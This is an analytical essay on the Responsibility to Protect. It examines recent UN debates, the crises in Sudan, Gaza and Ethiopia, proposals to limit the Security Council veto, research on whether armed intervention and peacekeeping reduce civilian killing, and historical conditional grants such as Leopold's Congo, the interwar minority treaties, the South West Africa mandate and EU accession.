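Cuba asked who decides when a state has failed, and complained that nothing guarantees the consent of the country concerned. Nicaragua and North Korea called R2P a cover for Western interference. Nigeria endorsed R2P, but its delegate appears to argue, in the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript of the morning session, that outsiders can invoke it only after a crisis spills across borders. That condition would exclude a genocide confined to one country, the case R2P most needs to cover.

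Russia said that R2P had "irrevocably discredited itself" in Libya, and it also objected to early-warning criteria that governments had not negotiated. Yet Russia had appealed to a responsibility to protect when it invaded Georgia in 2008. Aref (2026), representing Iran after the United States and Israel attacked it that February, argued in *Delegation's Statement at General Assembly* that states had never reached common ground on R2P and that some had used it to justify aggression. His first claim is hard to reconcile with the text that states adopted unanimously in 2005, though he was right that governments still dispute what follows from it.

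R2P has lost the support of the United States, the country best able to carry out a distant rescue. The US delegate called R2P "a dangerous concept" that erodes sovereignty and draws countries into conflicts beyond their strategic interests, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript of the afternoon session. In July 2011, while NATO was bombing Libya, Barton (2011) had applauded R2P's development on behalf of the same government in *Remarks by Ambassador Rick Barton*. Four years later, the United States (2015) was urging other governments to turn their agreement into action in Darfur, South Sudan, Burundi and Myanmar. It has refused to accept a legal duty to intervene since 2005, but its hostility to the principle is new.

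Pakistan's delegate complained instead that some of the governments that had argued for intervention in 2005 were now unwilling to carry out even the collective responsibility they had agreed to. Speakers representing 68 states mentioned Gaza, and many of them did so to argue that R2P would lose its authority if governments applied it only to their enemies.

### Sudan, Gaza and Ethiopia

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, have been at war since April 2023. In June 2024 the Security Council demanded that the paramilitaries end their siege of El Fasher. They ignored the demand, and nobody enforced it. UN investigators recommended an independent force to protect civilians, but Sudan's army-led government rejected the idea. In November 2024, Russia vetoed another resolution on protecting civilians, arguing that protecting them was the Sudanese government's responsibility.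 The paramilitaries captured El Fasher in October 2025 and massacred civilians there.

The week before the 2026 debate, Germany and its partners called an urgent debate in the UN Human Rights Council about El Obeid, another besieged Sudanese city. Britain was spending £3 million on Sudanese civil society groups, including journalists who track hate speech. These responses suggest that governments noticed the danger earlier than they had in Rwanda, but neither could stop an army at the edge of the city.

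The United States used its veto to protect Israel, its ally, during the war in Gaza. Hamas and other armed groups killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, and Israel's military campaign has since killed tens of thousands of Palestinians. By September 2025 the United States had vetoed six draft resolutions on the war, most of which demanded a ceasefire. It usually did so because the drafts did not condemn Hamas or make a ceasefire depend on the release of hostages. In November 2025 the Council endorsed an American peace plan that included an international force. South Africa and several other states accuse Israel of genocide, which Israel denies.

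Gaza also raises the question of whom a state must protect. Palestinians there are not Israeli citizens, but the leaders in 2005 wrote of a state's "populations" rather than its citizens. South Africa argued in the 2026 debate that an occupying power owes protection to everyone under its control.

Ethiopia is the most recent test. The African Union brokered an agreement that ended a war in the northern region of Tigray in November 2022. UN investigators warned in 2023 that further atrocities were likely, but governments let the investigators' mandate lapse that October. Large-scale fighting resumed across northern Ethiopia in late September 2026, and civilian casualties were mounting within two weeks (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Atrocity Alert No. 497* (2026)). Rwanda's delegate had told the General Assembly in July that the world lacked early action more than early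 warning, and Ethiopia fits that description.

### Can anyone restrain the veto?

Changing the UN Charter requires the agreement of all five permanent members, so most proposals to limit the veto ask them to restrain themselves voluntarily. In 2013, France proposed that they agree not to use it in cases of mass atrocity. The Secretary-General would determine whether such crimes were taking place if at least fifty states asked. But France made an exception for vital national interests, as the commission had in 2001, and a permanent member could claim one in nearly any case where it wanted to use its veto.

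France and Mexico now promote this idea together, and 118 states support it, according to the United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly* (2026). In 2015 a group of smaller states drafted a separate code of conduct for every member of the Security Council. States that sign it promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution to prevent or end atrocity crimes. China, Russia and the United States have not signed it. Britain and France have, but neither has cast a veto since 1989.

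Other proposals try to discourage vetoes or work around them. Since 2022, on Liechtenstein's initiative, the General Assembly has met to debate every veto, so the country that cast it has to hear other governments' criticism and usually explains its vote. The Assembly can also use the 1950 Uniting for Peace procedure to recommend, but not order, collective measures when the Council is deadlocked. In the 2026 debate, Georgia pointed to an existing Charter rule that requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully. The rule does not cover votes on the use of force, and the Council has rarely applied it.

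Even abolishing the veto would leave much of the problem unsolved. The Security Council did pass a demand to end the siege of El Fasher but, as in Rwanda, governments lacked the will to send enough troops or put enough pressure on the killers.

### Words, habits and Libya

The case that R2P has changed something rests on the annual debates, the new institutions and the way governments now argue. When Russia blocked the 2024 resolution on Sudan, it said that protecting civilians was the government's job, whereas Pakistan's defenders in 1971 could simply call the killing an internal matter. Others can at least ask a government that accepts this job whether it is doing it. But there is little evidence that this has prevented atrocities. Conley and Hazlett found a recent rise in perpetrators who change course, which could have many causes.

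Sceptics think only the vocabulary has changed, because governments still protect their allies and avoid risky rescues, as they did before 2005. The Security Council mentioned R2P in only a few resolutions before Libya and in dozens afterwards, but mostly to remind governments of their own duties. This record fits the sceptics' view, but it could also fit a slower change in which states accept the duty first and its enforcement much later.

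The growth in these references is evidence against the claim that Libya destroyed R2P altogether. Libya more plausibly damaged the part that concerns force. The Council has not authorised another such intervention since, and distrust of NATO made some governments more cautious about Syria. However, the Council had not authorised one before Libya either. The 2011 vote may have been an exception that depended on Gaddafi's isolation. If so, the Council might have been just as reluctant afterwards even if NATO had stopped at Benghazi.

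Better evidence could separate these explanations. If R2P helps prevention, countries that adopted national mechanisms should have fared better afterwards than countries at similar risk of atrocities that did not. Stable governments are probably the most eager to adopt such mechanisms, so researchers would have to allow for that. Cabinet papers and diplomatic cables could show whether officials sent mediators, money or troops because of the 2005 commitment, or decided first and added the R2P language later. Researchers could measure the damage from Libya by comparing how governments with no stake in a crisis voted on similar resolutions before and after 2011. The February 2012 vote on Syria suggests that at least some of them were still willing to support pressure short of force.

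## Does armed intervention reduce killing?

Large, armed UN peacekeeping forces seem to reduce the killing of civilians in civil wars if the host government lets them in. The evidence on using force against a government is thinner, and the main studies partly disagree. Foreign troops may slow a massacre already under way, but help for weak rebels can provoke a government into killing more people. Some scholars think the hope of rescue alone encourages revolts that end in massacre.

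### Why comparisons mislead

Outsiders often send troops to the bloodiest conflicts. Suppose they enter a war that is killing 1,000 civilians a month and cut the toll to 600, while a smaller war elsewhere kills 100 a month and no outside troops are sent. A researcher who compared the two wars would find six times as much killing in the war with intervention, even though the intervention was saving 400 lives a month.

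The bias can also make intervention look more effective than it is, if interveners pick weak opponents. NATO fought Gaddafi, who had no great-power patron, but not Assad, who had Russia's backing. Comparing the killing in a war before and after troops arrive avoids some of these problems, but outsiders tend to arrive when the killing is at its worst, so it might have declined anyway.

Researchers can adjust for measurable factors, such as the strength of the rebels or the number of people already dead, but not for a general's private plans. They also have few cases to study. Conley and Hazlett credited foreign armies with ending only four of the 43 largest atrocities since 1945. Studies of massacres also leave out cases where the threat of intervention prevented the killing altogether.

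### Taking sides

In 2005 the political scientist Matthew Krain examined every genocide and mass political killing under way between 1955 and 1997 to see whether different kinds of military intervention changed its severity. He found a measurable benefit only from interventions that openly challenged the killers or helped their victims, and not from impartial missions, according to ScienceBlog's *Direct military interventions can slow or stop genocide*. Even one country or organisation acting alone could make a difference. He also found that opposing the killers did not, on the whole, make things worse for the people under attack.

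*Armed intervention and civilian victimization in intrastate conflicts* (Wood, Kathman and Gent, 2012) found that in civil wars from 1989 to 2005, the side with foreign support killed fewer civilians, while the side that foreigners opposed killed more. Intervention on behalf of rebels was associated with roughly 40 percent more killing by the government. Wood, Kathman and Gent argue that a weakening army needs more supplies just as it loses the means to collect them. It also becomes less able to police the population, so it relies more on terror to stop people from helping the enemy.

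The two studies can both be right, because they cover different situations. The governments Krain studied were already committing mass murder, so they had less room to escalate, and foreign troops could get between them and their victims. Most governments in a civil war are not attempting genocide, and losing ground may give them a new reason to kill.

DeMeritt (2015), in *Delegating Death*, separates a leader's decision to order killings from the soldiers' willingness to carry them out. She finds that a government is less likely to order the killing of civilians when foreigners intervene on its side, which agrees with Wood and colleagues that a government with foreign support has less reason to start a massacre. When killing does occur, the death toll tends to be lower if foreigners intervene against the government. This agrees with Krain about massacres in progress, but it is harder to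 reconcile with Wood and colleagues' finding that such intervention increases the killing.

The finding is not really a reason to protect people by supporting the governments that abuse them. A government that feels secure may kill fewer people because it can imprison them instead. These studies also concentrate on deliberate attacks by the warring parties. They can miss civilians who die in crossfire or under the intervener's bombs, so an intervention could reduce massacres and still increase total deaths.

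### The hope of rescue

The political scientist Alan Kuperman argues in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008) that the prospect of armed intervention can lead to killing, much as insurance can encourage carelessness and fraud. Someone with theft insurance may park in a cheaper but less secure place, or even arrange for the car to be stolen. Similarly, a vulnerable minority that expects foreign protection may start a rebellion it would otherwise consider suicidal, and its leaders may deliberately provoke the government into attacking civilians so that outsiders will step in. But the intervention often comes too late or is too weak to save those civilians.

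This matters most if massacres usually follow rebellions. Kuperman cites a study by Barbara Harff and Ted Gurr in which the victims' group had challenged the state in at least 30 of 44 genocides and political mass killings between 1943 and 1988. In another study he cites, states were 18 times more likely to commit mass killing when both the guerrilla threat and popular support for the guerrillas rose from moderate to high. He admits that causation in the second study could run the other way, since atrocities also drive people to support guerrillas.

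Kosovo is Kuperman's best case. Albanians there had resisted Serbian rule peacefully for most of the 1990s, partly because their leaders expected a revolt to bring a massacre. The guerrillas of the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) expected one too when they began their campaign. Hashim Thaçi, a KLA founder and later Kosovo's president, admitted that they knew they were endangering "a great number of lives". Emrush Xhemajli, a KLA commander, told Kuperman they had known their attacks would have no military value. Dugi Gorani, an Albanian negotiator, said everyone realised that more civilian deaths made intervention more likely.

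These statements are unusually direct, but the KLA's leaders mostly made them after they had won, when they had some reason to present the war as a clever plan. The Albanians also had other reasons to abandon peaceful resistance. It had won them nothing in the 1995 peace talks on Bosnia, and in 1997 large numbers of weapons became available in neighbouring Albania. Kuperman answers that the weapons alone could never have defeated the Serbian army, so the rebels must have been counting on outside help. NATO's threats restrained the Serbs for a while. In October 1998 Milošević agreed to a ceasefire and began withdrawing troops, but he resumed his offensive after the KLA used the pause to retake territory.

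Kuperman had also accused rebels in Darfur of courting foreign help. Bellamy and Williams dispute his account of R2P's effects in *On the limits of moral hazard* (2012), which discusses Darfur among other conflicts. Other critics complain that the theory relies on a few cases, chosen because both a revolt and an intervention occurred. A fair test would also count the minorities that might have hoped for rescue but did not rebel. Kuperman himself cites figures showing that only 22 of 268 disadvantaged ethnic groups were fighting a serious rebellion in 1995, although interventions had become more common by then.

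Critics also point out that ethnic wars declined after 1993 while support for humanitarian intervention grew. That decline has since reversed. UCDP counted 61 conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since its records begin in 1946, although the Security Council had authorised no intervention like the one in Libya for more than a decade. Rebels' hope of intervention can hardly explain that increase, but the number of wars depends on so many things that neither trend is strong evidence for or against moral hazard.

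Another objection to the comparison with insurance is that insurers struggle with moral hazard mainly because they cannot see what their customers do, whereas a rebellion is public. Outsiders could therefore announce that they will not help groups that provoke a massacre. Kuperman similarly proposes that outsiders should not intervene in ways that benefit rebels unless the government is targeting civilians. However, Kosovo suggests that seeing the problem may not be enough. Confidential minutes of NATO's governing council had described the KLA as the "main initiator of the violence", but NATO still went to war on the KLA's side a few months later.

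Research on foreign intervention in general gives Kuperman some indirect support. *External Intervention, Identity, and Civil War* (Sambanis, Skaperdas and Wohlforth, 2017) reports statistical evidence that foreign intervention escalates internal conflicts. But foreigners often intervene to gain an ally or weaken a rival, and rebels who expect that kind of help don't need a massacre to attract it. Kuperman accepts that humanitarian intervention has saved thousands of lives and may have deterred some atrocities, but he claims that it also causes others.

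### How many people would have died in Libya?

*Did the R2P Foster Violence in Libya?* (Kuperman, 2019) attributes the start of Libya's revolt in February 2011 to Islamist militants and the example of Tunisia and Egypt, not to the hope of rescue. But Kuperman argues that the rebels would have given up in March, when Gaddafi's army was driving them back, if France and Britain had not signalled that help was coming. In his account, they could have fled to Egypt or accepted an amnesty, and the war would have ended with about 1,000 dead.

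Alan Kuperman's 2013 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Lessons from Libya*, estimates that NATO's intervention made the war about six times longer and caused at least 7,000 more deaths. By 2019 he put the additional deaths at 10,000 or more, counting the years of disorder after the war. MERIP's *Libya's Lessons* (2012) also questions whether NATO saved lives. It notes that Human Rights Watch had counted 233 deaths when a defecting Libyan diplomat first warned of genocide, and that most of the war's victims died after the UN authorised force.

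Other counts are lower. Jeangène Vilmer (2016), in *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya*, cites independent databases that put the whole war's toll between 2,000 and 6,000. If about 1,000 people had died by mid-March, then by those figures 1,000 to 5,000 died after NATO arrived. The new Libyan government reported 4,700 dead on the rebel side and 2,100 people missing from both sides. Jeangène Vilmer thinks Gaddafi's side probably lost no more than the rebels, which would make the total up to 11,500, counting the missing.

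The larger disagreement is about what Gaddafi would have done in Benghazi. Kuperman argues that Gaddafi's forces had avoided killing civilians. His evidence is that only 30 of the 949 people wounded in Misrata during the first seven weeks were women or children, and that there had been no bloodbath in the towns the army had recaptured. The Misrata figure is good evidence that the army did not shell homes at random, but weaker evidence that it spared civilians, because unarmed protesters were also mostly men. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2012 that Gaddafi's forces had committed crimes against humanity. Benghazi was larger than the recaptured towns and was the centre of the revolt, so Gaddafi may have intended to treat it more harshly.

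Jeangène Vilmer, who was advising the French foreign ministry when he wrote this, compares Libya with Syria, where 400,000 people had died in five years without a similar Western intervention against the government. He thinks the most likely alternative to NATO's bombing was a long war like Syria's, though he admits that Gaddafi had weaker forces than Assad and no ally willing to fight for him.

Those differences make a government victory easier to imagine in Libya than in Syria. It is less certain that a victory would have ended the killing, because Gaddafi's guards had massacred about 1,200 prisoners in 1996 and rebels had good reason to distrust an amnesty. On the available evidence, the intervention probably increased deaths in 2011, unless Gaddafi was planning a large massacre in Benghazi or would have faced a long insurgency afterwards, and nobody can rule out either possibility.

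### When a promise deters and when it invites revolt

*The Road to Hell?* (Kydd and Straus, 2013) models both the deterrence that supporters of intervention expect and the revolts that critics fear. In the model, a government first bargains with potential rebels. If they fail to agree, war begins and the government decides how many atrocities to commit. A third party then decides whether to intervene. All three try to anticipate what the others will do next.

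Simplified numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose a government has a 60 percent chance of winning a war if it spares civilians and an 80 percent chance if it massacres the rebels' supporters. If outsiders respond to a massacre by joining the rebels, the government's chance falls to 30 percent. A government that cares only about winning will refrain from massacre if it thinks outsiders are more than 40 percent likely to respond. At 40 percent, a massacre gives it the same 60 percent chance of winning as sparing civilians.

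| Chance that outsiders respond to a massacre | The government's choice | The rebels' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | Massacre | 20 percent |
| 30 percent | Massacre | 35 percent |
| 50 percent | Spare civilians | 40 percent |

A half-believed promise of intervention is the worst kind for civilians, because it makes revolt more attractive but fails to prevent a massacre. Kuperman thinks this happened in Kosovo. A credible promise prevents the massacre, but it also doubles the rebels' chance of winning and spares their families, so more groups may revolt.

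Whether a credible promise of intervention saves lives depends on how much it raises the chance of revolt. If the chance is 10 percent without the promise, and the resulting war would kill 10,000 civilians, the expected toll is 1,000. If the promise would cut the war's toll to 4,000, it saves lives as long as the chance of revolt stays below 25 percent.

Kydd and Straus find that outsiders can reduce the temptation to revolt by staying relatively neutral and punishing decision-makers in other ways. In the example, outsiders might stop a massacre and restore the original 60–40 odds instead of fighting for the rebels. They could then give the leaders responsible a penalty they dislike as much as losing 30 points of their chance of victory. This would deter the government as much as before, but if outsiders were 30 percent likely to act, the rebels' chance of winning would be 26 percent instead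 of 35. Kydd and Straus conclude that a well-designed commitment to intervene would reduce atrocities overall.

Real interveners may find this design hard to follow. Stopping an army from massacring people usually means attacking it, which helps its enemies. Leaders who expect punishment may also cling to power longer. In another model, *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* finds that interventions that make war less destructive for everyone increase the chance of conflict.

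*Subsidizing Rebels, Taxing Atrocities* (Kydd 2017) uses a closely related model to compare arming rebels with punishing atrocities. Each side's chance of winning is its share of total military strength. A government can add to its strength by attacking civilians, but doing so also harms it. Suppose the government starts with 40 units of strength and the rebels with 10, and each unit the government gains through atrocities harms it as much as losing 0.28 percentage points of its chance of victory. The government then does best by gaining about 10 units through atrocities. If outsiders give the rebels 5 more units, the government increases that to about 18, and the rebels' chance of winning rises only from 17 to 20 percent. If outsiders instead use punishment to raise the harm to 0.33 points per unit, the government gains only about 5 units through atrocities.

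In Kydd's model, arming weak rebels without enabling them to win also makes war more likely. He applies this to Syria, where the United States hoped that aid to the rebels would push Assad into negotiations. He notes that civil wars ending in negotiation last 15 years on average, compared with six for those ending in victory. But long wars may end in negotiation because both sides have had more time to tire of fighting, so the comparison does not show that seeking a balance prolongs wars. Penalties also make war somewhat more likely in the model by giving rebels less to fear, but can still reduce the expected number of atrocities.

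The threats and limited strikes over Syria's use of chemical weapons were at best a partial success, though Kydd (2022), in *Penalizing Atrocities*, counts them as a success for penalties. Assad gave up his declared stockpile after an American threat in 2013, but his forces used sarin again in 2017. The United States then bombed the airbase involved, but chemical attacks continued into 2018. Even if the strikes deterred some attacks, Assad could still kill people with ordinary bombs without facing any added penalty.

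### Armed peacekeepers and the need for consent

Unlike an invading army, peacekeepers operate with the host government's consent. They may use force to protect civilians, but they do not normally try to defeat the government or conquer territory. In *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013) tested whether larger missions protect civilians better. They compared the number of troops, police and observers in each mission with the number of civilians that governments and rebels killed each month.

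Shannon explains in a post that the study covered 36 African conflicts between 1991 and 2008, 12 of which had UN missions. Earlier research had often treated all missions alike, although the one in Somalia had up to 30,000 armed personnel and one in Burundi had only unarmed observers. The researchers found that killings fell sharply as the number of troops and police rose. Their model predicts about 106 civilian deaths in a month with no UN troops, and fewer than two with 8,000.

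Peacekeepers probably don't account for all of that difference. The UN finds it easier to deploy thousands of soldiers where fighting has already slowed or the parties have signed an agreement. But it also sends missions to very violent countries, which would make peacekeepers look less effective than they are. In *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars*, Hultman, Kathman and Shannon make this point about South Sudan, where many civilians died despite a UN mission and more might have died without one.

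Krain's finding that impartial missions did not help may conflict with other findings because of the period and cases he studied. His data end in 1997, two years before the Security Council first explicitly mandated a peacekeeping mission to protect civilians, in Sierra Leone. He also looked only at genocides and mass political killings, where an impartial force is most likely to be too small or too late. Conley and Hazlett likewise found no very large atrocity that neutral peacekeepers had ended. Peacekeepers may help most by keeping smaller massacres from growing.

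The case for sending many armed peacekeepers is therefore fairly strong in civil wars where the government accepts them. It is much weaker where the government is the main killer, because the government can refuse a mission, restrict its movements or expel it. In June 2023, Mali's military government told a UN force of more than 10,000 troops to leave, and the mission had ended by December. Missions are also limited by money, and in October 2025 the UN announced that it would cut about a quarter of its peacekeepers worldwide because of a funding shortage.

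When a state does not consent to intervention, the best evidence supports using force directly against the killers once mass murder has begun. India, Vietnam and Tanzania ended atrocities this way by defeating the governments responsible, but each had to launch a full invasion. Limited strikes to punish particular atrocities are reasonable in theory but have few clear successes. Little evidence supports giving weak rebels enough help to keep fighting but not to win, and both the Syrian war and the statistics on civil wars suggest that it can get more civilians killed.

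## What happened when territory or membership was granted on conditions?

Governments have sometimes granted territory or membership on the condition that the recipient treat people decently. Four such grants suggest that these conditions had the most effect while the recipient was still waiting for the benefit. To enforce them after that, outsiders needed a way to learn of abuses, a right to complain and something they could take away, and they rarely had all three.

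| | Condition | Who could check | Who could enforce | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congo Free State, 1885 | Care for the inhabitants, help suppress slavery, allow free trade | No official body | Nobody | Forced labour and mass death, until Belgium took over in 1908 |
| Poland, 1919 | Equal rights for minorities | The League of Nations, prompted by petitions | The League's Council, whose members could go to court | A few remedies, until Poland stopped cooperating in 1934 |
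| South West Africa, 1920 | Promote the inhabitants' well-being and report every year | A League commission, later the UN | The League's Council, where South Africa could block a decision, later the UN | Revocation in 1966 and independence in 1990 |
| European Union, from the 1990s | Democracy, the rule of law and respect for minorities | The European Commission | Member governments, which could refuse entry or later withhold money | Many applicants changed their laws, but Hungary weakened its courts after joining |

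### Leopold's Congo

Leopold II, king of the Belgians, wanted a colony, but his government did not, so he worked through a private organisation, the International Association of the Congo. It built stations along the river and persuaded chiefs to sign away their land. Leopold told foreign governments that the association would fight slavery and keep the region open to everyone's trade. The United States recognised the association in April 1884, and Germany followed in November, a week before the Berlin Conference opened.

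Fourteen states took part in the conference, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*. Most of them had recognised Leopold's association by the time the conference closed, partly because each large power preferred him to one of its rivals. He then ruled a territory more than 70 times the size of Belgium as his personal possession and called it the Congo Free State.

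Article 6 of the conference's General Act, reproduced in Vancouver Island University's *The Berlin Conference (1885)*, required every power in the Congo basin to watch over the "preservation of the native tribes", improve their moral and material well-being, and help suppress slavery. Article 5 banned trade monopolies, and Article 4 banned import duties, subject to review after 20 years. But the Act created no inspectors for Leopold's territory and set no penalty for a ruler who broke it. In 1890 the powers relaxed the ban on import duties because Leopold claimed he needed the money to fight slave traders.

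Wild rubber grew across much of the Congo, and demand for it rose quickly in the 1890s. Leopold had already claimed all "vacant" land, and he now reserved its rubber for his state and a few favoured companies. Officials gave each village a quota. Soldiers held women hostage until the men met it, and they burned villages and killed people who refused. Officers often demanded a severed hand for each bullet used, as proof that nobody had wasted it on hunting, and some soldiers cut hands from living people to reach the required number.

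Protestant missionaries reported some of this from the 1890s. Edmund Morel, a clerk at a British shipping company, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory but went back carrying mostly officers, guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying for the rubber. In 1903 Britain asked the other signatories to consider whether Leopold was breaking the Berlin Act, and got little response. It also sent its consul, Roger Casement, up the river. Casement, who had worked there in the 1880s, found that once-busy towns had lost most of their people. His report, which Britain published in 1904, included testimony from Africans about the killings and mutilations.

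Leopold appointed his own commission of inquiry, and in 1905 it confirmed most of Casement's findings. Belgium annexed the Congo in 1908, took on its debts and granted Leopold 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices. Britain withheld recognition of the annexation until 1913, by which time Belgium had dismantled much of the rubber system.

Nobody knows how many people died. The colony had no proper census until the 1920s, when officials put the population at about 10 million. In 1919 a Belgian commission had guessed that the population had halved since the start of colonial rule. That would mean a fall of about 10 million, the figure popular histories usually give. Some demographers assume a smaller starting population and estimate a decline of between one and five million. Sleeping sickness, smallpox and a falling birth rate caused much of the decline, though forced labour and hunger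 made disease more deadly.

Campaigners could quote the promise in Article 6, but no signatory published a thorough investigation for 19 years. British merchants also objected to Leopold's monopolies, so Britain's government had a commercial reason to act as well as a humanitarian one.

### The minority treaties

The peace settlement after the First World War put millions of people under governments dominated by another ethnic group. In Poland, about a third of the population belonged to minorities, mainly Ukrainians, Jews, Belarusians and Germans. As a condition of the settlement, the victorious powers required Poland to sign a treaty in June 1919 that promised its minorities citizenship, equality before the law, freedom of worship and some schooling in their own languages. Czechoslovakia, Romania, Yugoslavia and Greece signed similar treaties.

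The Council of the League of Nations guaranteed these rights. Anyone could send the League a petition, but petitioners had no right to a hearing. A committee, usually of three Council members, looked at the complaints and settled most of them in private talks with the accused government. If that failed, any Council member could raise the matter formally and take the government to the Permanent Court of International Justice.

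This procedure sometimes helped. In 1923 the court advised that Poland had broken its treaty by evicting German settlers from their farms, and Poland later paid compensation. Ukrainians had less success. In 1930 Polish police and cavalry raided hundreds of Ukrainian villages after a wave of sabotage, beating people and wrecking their property. The Council took until 1932 to deal with the petitions and did not punish Poland. Germany had a seat on the Council and could speak up for Germans abroad, but Ukrainians had no state to do that for them.

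The treaties did not bind the great powers. Italy acquired large German-speaking and Slavic minorities in 1919 but owed them nothing under the treaties. Germany had accepted minority protection only in Upper Silesia, a border region covered by a 1922 agreement with Poland. In 1933 Franz Bernheim, a Jewish employee who had lost his job there, petitioned the League against the new Nazi government's racial laws. Germany suspended those laws in Upper Silesia until the agreement expired in 1937, but Jews in the rest of the country had no treaty to appeal to. The protection lasted only four years, and the Nazis were still cautious about foreign opinion in 1933, but the case is unusually direct evidence that an enforceable promise could protect people from their government.

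On 13 September 1934, Poland's foreign minister, Józef Beck, told the League that his government would no longer cooperate with its supervision of minority rights. The Taranaki Daily News' *Bombshell at Geneva* (1934) reported that he did so because the other powers had ignored Poland's requests to apply the same rules to everyone. The journalist Bernstein quoted Beck as making any return to cooperation depend on a "uniform general system". The timing suggests another motive, since five days later the Soviet Union joined the League with a permanent Council seat, from which it could have taken up the complaints of Ukrainians and Belarusians in Poland.

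Britain's foreign secretary replied that no state could release itself from such obligations unilaterally, according to Papers Past's *League of Nations*. France and Italy also protested, but nobody imposed a penalty. That November, a British member of parliament asked what the government was doing to see that the treaties were carried out, and mentioned the frequent petitions from Ukrainians (Hansard, 1934).

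Beck was right that the system was unfair, but he ended outside supervision in Poland without extending it to anyone else. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Three Powers Arraign Poland* reports that the head of the Jewish deputies in Poland's parliament said Jews had never benefited from the treaty or sought the League's help under it. He spoke while the Polish press was celebrating Beck's announcement, when a minority leader who defended foreign supervision risked looking disloyal. Fear of looking disloyal probably also kept many people from petitioning.

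### South Africa's mandate

The League supervised its mandates more closely. These were former German and Ottoman territories it had entrusted to the victors. South Africa had conquered German South West Africa, now Namibia, in 1915 and wanted to annex it, but accepted a mandate in 1920 instead. As the International Court of Justice (1966) recorded, South Africa had to promote the inhabitants' well-being and social progress "to the utmost" and report annually to the League's Council.

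A commission of experts examined these reports, but it made no visits and received the inhabitants' petitions only through the South African government. In 1922 South African troops and aircraft killed about 100 members of the Bondelswarts, a Nama community that had resisted a tax on hunting dogs. The commission criticised the government, but the League did not punish it.

When the League dissolved in 1946, South Africa asked the UN to let it annex the territory. The UN refused, and South Africa soon stopped sending reports and extended apartheid there. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that the mandate still existed and that the UN had inherited the League's supervision. But advisory opinions do not bind states, so in 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued for a binding judgment that apartheid broke the mandate.

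In 1962 the judges accepted jurisdiction by eight votes to seven, as Bishop notes. In July 1966 they split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote dismissed the case on the ground that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right to bring it. Six of the seven judges who had opposed jurisdiction in 1962 were still on the case, and all voted to dismiss it. A slightly different group of judges might well have ruled on apartheid.

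In the *South-West Africa Cases (Second Phase)* (1966), the International Court of Justice reasoned that League members could sue over rights that a mandate gave directly to them or their citizens, but could not enforce South Africa's duties towards the inhabitants, which it owed to the League as a whole. The court found that members had not gained that right when the League dissolved, even if this left nobody able to demand that South Africa keep its promises.

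Ethiopia and Liberia argued that individual members must have had a right to sue, because the League had no other way to control a government that ignored it. The Council normally needed unanimity, and South Africa could vote there on its own mandate. The judges answered that a system that deliberately let the governing state block the Council was unlikely to have let other members bypass the Council by suing. They also pointed out that the minority treaties explicitly gave Council members a right to sue. Their reading of the 1920 documents was plausible, but it left the inhabitants with rights that no one could enforce in court. The court later took a broader view of who may sue over genocide.

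Three months after the ruling, the UN General Assembly voted 114 to 2 to end the mandate. South Africa and Portugal voted against, and Britain, France and Malawi abstained, according to South African History Online's *UN ends SA mandate over South West Africa*. The General Assembly's *Question of South West Africa* (1966) declared that South Africa had failed in its duties and that the UN was now directly responsible for the territory. South Africa rejected the decision and stayed in the territory.

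The Security Council asked the International Court of Justice about the consequences, and in 1971 the judges advised by thirteen votes to two that South Africa had to leave. They reasoned that a state that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that came with them. The right to end a treaty after a serious breach exists even if the treaty does not mention it, and does not depend on the offender's consent. The court's *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971) adds that other UN members had to avoid dealings that implied recognition of South Africa's rule. The judges made exceptions for acts such as registering births and marriages, so that non-recognition would not harm the inhabitants. They also acknowledged that the General Assembly could not itself make South Africa withdraw.

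South Africa kept control of the territory for almost two more decades, while guerrillas of the South West Africa People's Organisation (SWAPO) fought its troops. In 1978 the Security Council approved a plan for elections under UN supervision, but South Africa and the United States then insisted that Cuban troops leave neighbouring Angola first. Heavy fighting in Angola, the cost of the war and the easing of the Cold War led to an agreement in December 1988. SWAPO won the elections in 1989, and Namibia became independent in March 1990, more than 23 years after the revocation.

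The revocation did not end South African rule, and the war and the bargain over Angola probably did more to end it. But the revocation made it harder for South Africa to turn its occupation into lawful ownership. Foreign governments refused to recognise the local administrations South Africa set up, and when South Africa was ready to leave, the UN already had a plan for the transition.

### Joining the European Union

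In the 1990s, most of the formerly communist countries of central and eastern Europe wanted to join the European Union (EU), which could refuse to admit them. In 1993 the EU announced that applicants needed democracy, the rule of law and respect for minorities.

Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, tested whether such conditions changed laws on ethnic minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania. She divided the decade's disputes into 64 cases by issue and by government, and interviewed 76 people. The EU and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, could make membership depend on a particular reform, but sometimes they relied on advice, praise and criticism instead. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) could only use persuasion, because all four countries already belonged to it.

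When membership was at stake, almost three-quarters of cases ended with a law that met international standards. When the organisations used persuasion alone, only 8 percent did. Even where domestic opposition was strong, conditions produced some change in seven of twelve cases. For cases with such opposition, Kelley's statistical model estimates a 57 percent chance of full compliance with conditions, compared with 3 percent for persuasion alone.

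After independence, Latvia had about 700,000 residents without citizenship, most of them Russian speakers. In June 1994 its parliament passed a law that would have let only about 2,000 people a year become citizens. At that rate, naturalising all of them would have taken 350 years. The Council of Europe warned that it could not admit Latvia with such a law. The prime minister asked the president to send the law back to parliament, which dropped the quotas within weeks. Romania promised a law on minorities when it joined the Council of Europe in 1993. Once it was a member, the council could only criticise it, and Romania never passed the law, although some of its provisions later appeared in other legislation.

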